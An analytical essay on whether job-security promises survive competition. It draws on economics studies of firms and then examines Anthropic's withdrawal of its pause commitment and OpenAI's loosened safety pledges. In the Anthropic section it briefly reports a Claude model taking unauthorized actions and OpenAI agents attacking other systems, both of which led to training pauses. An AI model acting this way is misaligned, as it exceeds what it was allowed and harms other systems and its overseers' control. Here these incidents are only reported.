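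None of these agreements has been in force for long, and most were signed while employers were still finding out what AI could do. Employers and unions are dividing gains and losses whose size they do not know, as they did on the docks in 1960. Kaiser Steel's formula would handle that uncertainty better than a fixed payment, but Kaiser Permanente's AI agreement does not include a share of the savings from AI.

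### Do contracts last longer than company policies?

Contract guarantees do not obviously last longer than voluntary pledges. The Jobs Bank lasted 25 years and Volkswagen's first guarantee lasted 30, while IBM avoided layoffs for about half a century and Southwest for 53 years without any contract that required it. The comparison is weak, however, because unions tend to win guarantees from large employers that are already profitable, and IBM and Southwest are famous because their records were so long.

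Pacific Bell and IBM needed nobody's consent when they wanted to end their job-security pledges, whereas GM had to get the union's agreement even when it was close to bankruptcy. Volkswagen gave notice that it was ending its guarantee, much as Pacific Bell had, but signed a new one within about three months.

The earlier example of a permanent shock, with d = 0.9, shows why a contract can make that difference. Layoffs would save the company 150 but destroy trust worth 90. If a contract forces the company to wait three years, the saving is worth only about 109 today (150 × 0.9³). But when the contract expires, the company again compares 150 with 90 and ends the guarantee, so the contract alone only delays the layoffs.

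A union can change the result in two ways. It can threaten a strike that would cost the company at least 60, the difference between 150 and 90. Or it can help the company shrink through buyouts and retirements. If these remove half of the surplus workers, dismissing the rest would save only 75. The company would then lose more than it gained by breaking its promise to them, though it would have to pay for the buyouts. Volkswagen's workers used both methods in 2024.

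The second method preserves a guarantee by reducing the number of people who need it, so it does not help when the whole business is failing, as at Kaiser Steel. It can also shift some of the burden onto people who are not yet employees. Volkswagen's contracts have long included rules on keeping apprentices after their training, and those rules are among the terms the company gave notice in September 2026 that it would end.

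## What studies of many firms show about competition and job security

Famous cases such as IBM and Lincoln Electric may be poor guides to how ordinary employers behave. Economists and sociologists have looked for the same patterns in data on hundreds or thousands of firms, few of which ever announced a pledge. Most of these researchers study implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings that an employer will keep pay or jobs steady in bad times, usually in return for somewhat lower average pay.

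### Import competition and pay

Bertrand (2004), in *From the Invisible Handshake to the Invisible Hand*, tested whether import competition weakens one such understanding, that an employer will not cut pay just because replacements have become easier to find.

Bertrand found evidence that competition makes pay depend more on current unemployment and less on unemployment at the time of hiring. We would expect both changes if competition leads companies to stop honoring the terms on which they hired people. Suppose a company hires one machinist when unemployment is 4 percent and an equally good one when it is 9 percent. The first has more bargaining power and starts on higher pay. If the company honors its original terms, the first machinist will still earn more years later. If it pays the going rate instead, both will earn the same, and both will earn less when unemployment rises.

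It is hard to be sure that competition caused these changes in pay practices. Imports often rise because domestic producers are already in trouble, and the same trouble could change how they pay people. Bertrand therefore looked at changes in import competition caused by exchange rates. If the dollar rises from 100 yen to 120, a Japanese machine priced at 10 million yen falls from $100,000 to about $83,000 for an American buyer. The American machine industry did nothing to cause that fall, so if its pay practices then change, foreign competition is a likely reason. The method can't fully separate the effects of imports from those of exports, because a strong currency also reduces companies' sales abroad.

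In a 1999 version of the paper, Bertrand found that both effects were larger in industries where companies had a lot of debt. This may be because companies cut pay to avoid running out of money, or because lower profits leave them with less reason to protect their workers' trust. Being able to borrow might lead a company to keep its word in the first case, but would not in the second.

Where the competition comes from may also matter. *International Competition and Rent Sharing in French Manufacturing* uses a large panel of French firms and finds that imports from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, reduced workers' bargaining power. Imports from low-wage countries had less effect.

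### Temporary and permanent losses

In *Insurance within the Firm*, Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2005) matched Italian social security records to company accounts to follow the pay of 9,203 workers at 4,691 firms between 1982 and 1994. They measured each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other companies for materials and services. Wages and profits both come out of this amount. They removed the changes in value added that a firm shared with its industry, its region or the whole economy.

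A firm's value added might fall by 10 percent for one year because a machine broke, or permanently because the firm lost its biggest customer. The two drops look identical in the first year, so the economists used the surrounding years to tell them apart. Roughly, they estimated the response to temporary shocks from changes that reversed the next year, and the response to permanent shocks from changes that lasted over a five-year window.

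When a firm's value added fell temporarily by 10 percent, its workers' pay fell by about 0.05 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the drop was permanent, pay fell by about 0.7 percent. The average worker took home €13,363 a year, so the temporary drop cost that worker about €7 once and the permanent one about €90 every year.

Even €90 per worker is small compared with what the firm lost. A firm with 100 such workers and value added of €3 million would lose €300,000 a year from a permanent 10 percent fall in value added. The pay cuts would recover about €9,000 of that. The owners would bear the other €291,000 unless the firm saved money elsewhere, most obviously by employing fewer people.

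Guiso and his coauthors did not study how often firms did that. Their main sample includes only people who worked full-time in one job for the whole year. Adding people who had changed employers slightly lowered the response of pay to permanent shocks, from 0.069 to 0.053, but this still measured only pay within a job, so someone who lost a job and earned nothing would not appear as a pay cut. The study is good evidence that firms treat temporary and permanent losses differently, but it probably makes workers look safer than they were.

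Some of the protection also came from contracts. In the Italian machinery industry, industry-wide agreements set about four-fifths of pay, so an employer could adjust only the rest. A pay cut after a permanent loss does not necessarily mean that the employer broke an understanding, because workers may have been receiving a share of profits that no longer existed. Pistaferri later wrote in *Firm-Level Risks, Lifetime Earnings Uncertainty, and Household Savings* that separating permanent from temporary shocks may in principle help distinguish the two explanations.

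The general result also holds outside Italy. Guiso and Pistaferri (2019), in *The insurance role of the firm*, reviewed estimates from many Western countries and concluded that firms protect pay to a large extent but far from completely.

### Family firms and jobs

Of these studies, *Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms* deals most directly with job security. Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi (2018) used data on 7,822 firms in 41 countries from 1988 to 2013 to measure how much a firm's employment changed when its own sales, or its industry's, rose or fell. They expected family owners to make more credible promises, because a family that owns a firm for generations has its own reputation at stake and can usually block a takeover.

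Employment was steadier in family firms than in others. When a country paid no unemployment benefits, family firms protected jobs almost completely from changes in sales. When benefits replaced half of a worker's previous pay, the protection was about a third smaller. Protection in other firms did not change significantly with benefits. The difference between family and other firms remained in comparisons of similar firms in the same country and industry, so it is unlikely to come only from the kinds of business that families own.

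Workers seem to have accepted lower wages in exchange for the security. In countries without benefits, family firms' wages were about 6 percent lower than other firms', though more than half of the firms had no wage data. Family firms also let pay vary more with sales, as Lincoln Electric does. A researcher who looked only at pay would count Lincoln among the employers that protect their workers least, which seriously limits wage studies as evidence about job security.

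The link between public benefits and how many jobs family firms protected disappeared when the change in sales was persistent. This fits the Italian result but is less direct evidence, because it concerns how firms responded to benefits rather than how many jobs they cut.

Firms' finances also limited how well they could protect jobs. Ellul and colleagues found that family firms absorbed losses through their profits, dividends and cash reserves. These firms protected jobs in ordinary recessions, but less so in banking crises, when it was hard to borrow. Ellul and colleagues also cite Sharpe's finding that employment in the United States varied more with the economy at companies with more debt. Bertrand's result for indebted industries and the contrast between IBM and the less wealthy Digital are consistent with this.

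### Takeovers as a breach of trust

Southwest Airlines carried out its first mass layoffs within months of a settlement with an outside investor. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) proposed a general explanation for why a change of control might end a promise.

They argue that owners benefit from being trusted. Workers will put effort into learning skills that are useful only at one company if they expect it to reward them later, but the company can't write every such reward into a contract. Owners therefore appoint managers who really feel bound by their promises, such as people who have spent 30 years at the company and owe their rise to its staff. Once the workers have done their part, breaking the promises may become profitable, but these managers refuse to do it. An outsider who buys the company against the managers' wishes can replace them, break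 the promises and keep the gain, so the buyer can offer shareholders more than the market price.

A buyer may gain more from a modest pay cut than from ending terrible investments, because payrolls are usually much larger than profits. Suppose a company has 14 workers at $5 each, spends $20 on materials and sells its output for $100, leaving a profit of $10. If investors want a 10 percent return, the company is worth $100. Promising its workers 5 percent more than it needs to pay them costs $3.50 a year and lowers the company's value by $35. If managers instead wasted half of each year's profit on projects worth half their cost, the value would fall by about $25.

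Shleifer and Summers's main case is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. Icahn paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million over what the shares had been worth before he began buying. He saved at least $200 million a year, mostly by cutting pilots' pay by about 30 percent and machinists' by 15 percent, and by replacing many flight attendants with lower-paid recruits. Shleifer and Summers valued these savings at $800 million, using a high discount rate of 25 percent, and subtracted $200 million for shares the employees received. The remaining $600 million was one and a half times the upper estimate of the premium.

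That figure assumes the savings would last forever. If they had lasted five years, the same method puts the workers' net loss at about $340 million, still roughly the whole premium. But TWA is a weak example of a broken promise. Its wages dated from a period of government regulation, its managers already had bad relations with the unions, and the airline was losing money. Shleifer and Summers concede that the case does not strictly fit their model. The case shows that workers' losses can pay for a takeover, which can happen whether or not anyone had promised the workers anything.

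Other evidence from the time was mixed. Brown and Medoff studied several hundred acquisitions of small companies in Michigan and found that employment and wages rose afterwards. Shleifer and Summers replied that their own argument didn't apply to these acquisitions, which were almost certainly friendly purchases by buyers who wanted to expand. Bengt Holmstrom, commenting on Shleifer and Summers's paper, accepted that the TWA workers had lost a great deal but called one case "thin evidence from which to generalize". He added that workers might gain from a takeover that rescued a failing company.

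*Shareholder Value and Workforce Downsizing, 1981-2006* (Jung 2012) provides a broader test, using 5,717 layoff announcements by 681 large American companies, found in newspapers and newswires. Jung compared each company with itself at other times, accounting for its profits, debts and share price. He estimated that permanent layoff announcements were about 2.4 times as frequent in the quarter after a hostile takeover bid.

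This partly supports Shleifer and Summers. But hostile bids occurred in only about one in 500 quarters, and companies that attract them may have problems that Jung's controls miss. Jung also counted bids rather than completed takeovers, so in some cases the existing managers may have announced the layoffs themselves to raise the share price and keep the bidder out. If so, a credible threat to a company's managers may be enough to make it break its promises, even without a takeover.

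### Strikes and permanent layoffs

Jung used the same data to ask whether unions had slowed the shift from temporary to permanent layoffs. A temporary layoff includes a promise to call workers back when business improves. By one estimate, at least three-quarters of American manufacturing workers laid off in the 1970s returned to their old employer. In the early 1980s, the companies in Jung's data announced about as many temporary layoffs as permanent ones, but by the 2000s they announced about one temporary layoff for every ten permanent ones.

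Jung's statistical analysis starts in 1984 and separates the rest of the 1980s from later years. After the 1980s, companies that had been through a large work stoppage in the past year announced permanent layoffs 22 percent less often. *Labor unions' decline since the 1980s has given corporate management a free hand* (Jung 2015), a summary of the published version, puts the figure at 32 percent, so the exact size depends on how he specified the model. During the 1980s, strikes did not have this effect, and the estimates imply that permanent layoffs became more frequent after them. Jung blames the Reagan administration, which fired 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981 and encouraged employers to resist unions. Many strikes in those years may also have been about job cuts that were already coming.

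Union membership mattered less than strikes. After the 1980s, each additional percentage point of membership in an industry was associated with 4.6 percent more frequent temporary layoffs, but membership had no detectable effect on permanent ones. Jung's results therefore support the view that a union can protect jobs by making layoffs expensive, as Volkswagen's workers did in 2024. They offer weaker support for the idea that falling membership caused the rise in permanent layoffs.

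Permanent layoffs may also have become more common because more of the losses were permanent. A steelmaker that has lost its customers to imports has no work to call its employees back to. Jung controlled for sales and profits, but these do not measure how long a company expected its losses to last.

### When promises fail

These results fit the condition for a self-enforcing promise, since employers protected their workers less when losses were permanent, money was short or a hostile bidder appeared. Competition probably weakens job-security promises largely by creating these conditions, so the same rise in imports could lead an indebted company to break its promise while a richer rival keeps its own.

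These studies do not show how often explicit pledges survive. Bertrand and the Italian study measured pay, Ellul and colleagues measured the number of jobs, and Jung counted layoff announcements, though companies may lay off fewer people than they announce. A stable workforce does not prove that a company promised job security, and Japan's high retention rates do not prove that employers there kept their promises.

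It is also unclear whether explicit pledges do better or worse than the informal understandings in these data. A public promise is more embarrassing to break, but employers may make one because their workers have begun to doubt them. To find out, researchers would have to record pledges when employers make them and follow every one through later shocks, including those that employers drop without announcing it.

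## Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with notes on what changed, so its pledge is easier to track than most employers' promises. The company made its pause commitment in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it said it had met one of its own thresholds for dangerous AI progress.

### The pledge and its escape clauses

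The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set for the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic did not have them ready, the company had to hold the model back and stop training stronger ones until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would need.

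Under the 2023 text, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. An ordinary commercial rival, however careless, would not have qualified as such an emergency.

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). But it also widened the escape clause, so that a careless competitor could now release Anthropic from the pledge. If another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the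 overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky had suggested a similar clause the month before.

Anthropic also made smaller changes. It had promised to test its models every three months, but admitted that it had once been three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees capable of stealing a model, but it made this change in the same month that it first had to meet the standard.

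### What the pledge achieved

The best evidence that the pledge worked is the safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says staff worked on such safeguards sooner because the RSP made them a requirement for launching a model.

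The company also credits the RSP with influencing others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's rivals might have written frameworks anyway, but Anthropic's came first, and the later ones followed the same if-then design.

Anthropic's list of achievements does not include a pause. The company says it could put ASL-3 in place alone and "at reasonable costs". The pledge therefore seems to have made Anthropic build safeguards it could afford. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would have stopped training if stopping had been expensive. Similarly, a job guarantee that lasted through calm years is weak evidence that the employer would keep it in a downturn.

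### Why Anthropic dropped it

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which the best choice for everyone may be a bad choice for anyone who makes it alone. The company argued that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers. If a careful developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

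Anthropic's second reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, since knowing the biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

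Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Because of this uncertainty, it could say only that a model might have crossed one, which persuaded hardly anyone. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

The third reason was that no company may be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, whose highest standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is meant to stop the most capable government hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

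The collective action argument is serious, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports it. But every company in the race can use the same argument, including those Anthropic worries about. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, since Anthropic had already dealt with it by applying ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. At the next level, though, the same caution could have meant stopping work because of an inconclusive test.

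The timing suggests cost played a large part. On February 10, two weeks before the new version of its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

### What replaced it

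The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could automate AI research, for example, they call for a strong argument that even a hostile government could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behavior.

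The company promised to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. It also made three additions:

- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" but which Anthropic grades itself on.
- **Outside review** of a Risk Report if it covers sufficiently capable models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

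These have had some effect. One goal in the Roadmap was to develop an in-house method of finding ways around the safeguards that worked at least as well as hundreds of outside participants in a reward program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. If a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it also needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its mission.

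None of the additions requires Anthropic to stop. Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and that it will continue anyway, as long as it explains why.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. Their best argument is that the pledge was meant for the very situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping it. A company that promises to stop if it cannot build adequate safeguards is still bound by that promise when it discovers that it may be unable to build them. Anthropic also says it recognized from the start that it probably could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

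Anthropic's defenders can reply that the RSP was always open to revision, and that the company changed it publicly and gave its reasons. It didn't keep the old wording and quietly stop following it, as an employer might by pushing people into "voluntary" departures. Anthropic never claimed that its rivals had triggered the 2024 escape clause. It rewrote the policy, much as Pacific Bell rewrote its job guarantee.

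Openness is a merit, but it doesn't answer the charge. People who joined Anthropic, invested in it or supported it politically because of the pause commitment relied on a promise that the company could change without their consent. They were also entitled to very little warning, whereas Pacific Bell's managers had about six months' notice. Anthropic's current policy requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, but it lets the company publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

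### When Appendix A requires a delay

Version 3.0 kept some commitments to delay in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", but they depend on what rivals do. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by its threshold for automating AI research. Neither would require Anthropic to wait if a model could help design a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI research enough to meet that threshold.

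The "Anthropic in the lead" commitment applies if the company has such a model, or will imminently have one, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it built the model in March, expected no rival to match it before December, and needed six months to finish its safeguards, it would have to wait until September. But if Anthropic learned in June that a rival was only weeks behind, it could go ahead with its safeguards half finished, because the commitment can require it to use up its lead but not to fall behind.

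"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs, it must delay until it catches up. This scenario could put Anthropic behind, but it requires strong evidence about every rival. If there are four rivals, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of finding such evidence about each, it has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of finding it for all four.

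The last commitment, "General upleveling", applies when a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise any delay.

| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model | Does Appendix A require a delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until Anthropic has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
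| Rivals have one, and strong evidence shows that all of them have the risk contained | Yes, if Anthropic's safeguards are weaker |
| Rivals have one, and at least one has poor safeguards | No |
| Rivals are close, and nobody outside knows how good their safeguards are | No |
| One rival has a better safeguard that is cheap to copy | Not for that reason alone |

Appendix A requires no delay when the race is close and some developers are careless or secretive, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. The 2024 escape clause would also have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. But the old policy required Anthropic to stop unless it concluded that a rival was creating the danger anyway, whereas it may now continue unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are safe. So Anthropic may now continue when it is unsure, and it acknowledges that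 it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but this is a statement of intent that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### The threshold in November 2026

The threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research, with even faster progress likely to follow.

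Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a combined 9-fold improvement. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the researchers' output might not be enough to achieve that.

Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and that AI systems doing research restored the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace, but this would not meet the revised threshold, because the overall trend might simply continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also lets Anthropic depend heavily on AI systems for research without meeting the threshold.

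Anthropic made the announcement in the prospectus for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that document. On October 26 the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it admitted that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on its current models. One day earlier, it had reported that the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

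Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Those details determine whether Appendix A applies, because the appendix covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop". A company can expect its progress to double without having such a model or being about to develop one.

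Even if it does have one, neither commitment to delay seems likely to apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote on November 30 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. It also could not easily show that every rival had contained catastrophic risk, because OpenAI had paused some of its training that year after its agents attacked other systems.

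The original pledge would have been harder to satisfy. Under the policy that Anthropic dropped in February, the company would have needed stronger safeguards to continue after crossing a threshold for dramatically faster AI development, unless it invoked the 2024 escape clause. The definitions differ, so it is not certain that the old pledge would have forced a pause in November. But Anthropic would at least have had to show either that it had the safeguards or that a rival's actions allowed it to use the escape clause.

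### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the threshold statement, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The threshold of 2 is well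 inside that interval, so the index does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI easily accounts for the substantial share that the policy requires, and the remaining doubt is whether progress has doubled.

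METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in its August Risk Report, which covered models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

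METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not. So Anthropic's judgment was defensible, but its public wording, "not yet", hid how close the call was and gave readers no way to guess the 1.97 figure.

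This counts in favor of the new system, because an outside reviewer read the private report and told the public that it differed from the published one. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication of a separate review in October, which covered the risk that models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The RSP promises reviewers more freedom when a review is mandatory, restricting only their disclosure of Anthropic's confidential information.

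### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic has paused twice since it dropped the commitment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. In the November essay, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

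Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". His explanation does not mention Appendix A. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. If the company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the shares jumped, so investors did not seem worried. They may have thought the delay harmless, or even taken it as a sign of how powerful the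 next model would be.

Anthropic can afford a short delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Unlike IBM and Digital, it dropped its pledge while growing very fast. It fears losing its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

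Some critics think six weeks is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends entirely on what the company believes.

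The two pauses show that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when no rule requires it, but not that it would slow down for as long as its safeguards needed, as it originally pledged.

### Replaced

The pause commitment counts as replaced because Anthropic withdrew it and, on the same day, promised to publish its risks, submit to some outside review and delay in certain situations. Unlike IBM's severance terms, most of these promises were new, and METR's reviews show that some of them matter in practice.

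"Narrowed" understates the change, although the pledge could be called that because Appendix A still requires a delay in some situations. The old policy made stopping the default, whereas the new one makes continuing the default. The argument for "abandoned" is stronger. Publishing a risk is no substitute for refusing to create it, and the situations in which Appendix A requires a delay may never occur. If Anthropic releases highly capable models without ever finding that Appendix A applies, the part of the new policy closest to the original pledge will not have restrained the company.

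When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, version 3.4, in force since July, was still current. Under that version, the next Risk Report is due by about February 2027 and must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry.

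## Safety commitments at OpenAI and other AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, also loosened its promises. It let a promise about safety research lapse, and then in April 2025 it gave itself room to adjust its safety commitments in response to careless rivals. But OpenAI also provides the best evidence that such commitments can survive competition, because in 2026 it twice interrupted the training of its newest models while competing very closely with its rivals.

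### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at that level. A "Critical" capability could cause severe harm in a new way, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

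The revision added a competitor-contingent clause. If another developer builds or releases a model with a High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
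- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, but not by any particular margin. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 percent of misuse attempts and the rival's blocked 50 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to 60 percent and still meet the condition. The second condition gets easier to meet as the rival gets more reckless, because a person who can already get dangerous help elsewhere gains little from OpenAI's model. The public acknowledgment is probably the strongest protection, since the rival and outside experts could then dispute OpenAI's reasoning.

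OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, where the four conditions would not apply. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

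Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The same revision removed political persuasion and other forms of manipulation from the framework and left them to be handled under OpenAI's usage policies. In terms of the four outcomes, OpenAI narrowed its pledge in 2025.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It is not yet clear whether the rewrite will keep the clause about rivals. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*, and in late September it was still working on a new one to cover training. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level,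 but Astra, the model it was preparing to release, reached that level before the update.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Keeping the promise would mean forgoing profitable uses of that computing power, because a chip running alignment experiments can't train or run a product at the same time.

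The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20 percent referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. The wording also left unclear whether the team should get 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years.

Even so, OpenAI does not seem to have kept the pledge. In May 2024 Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups.

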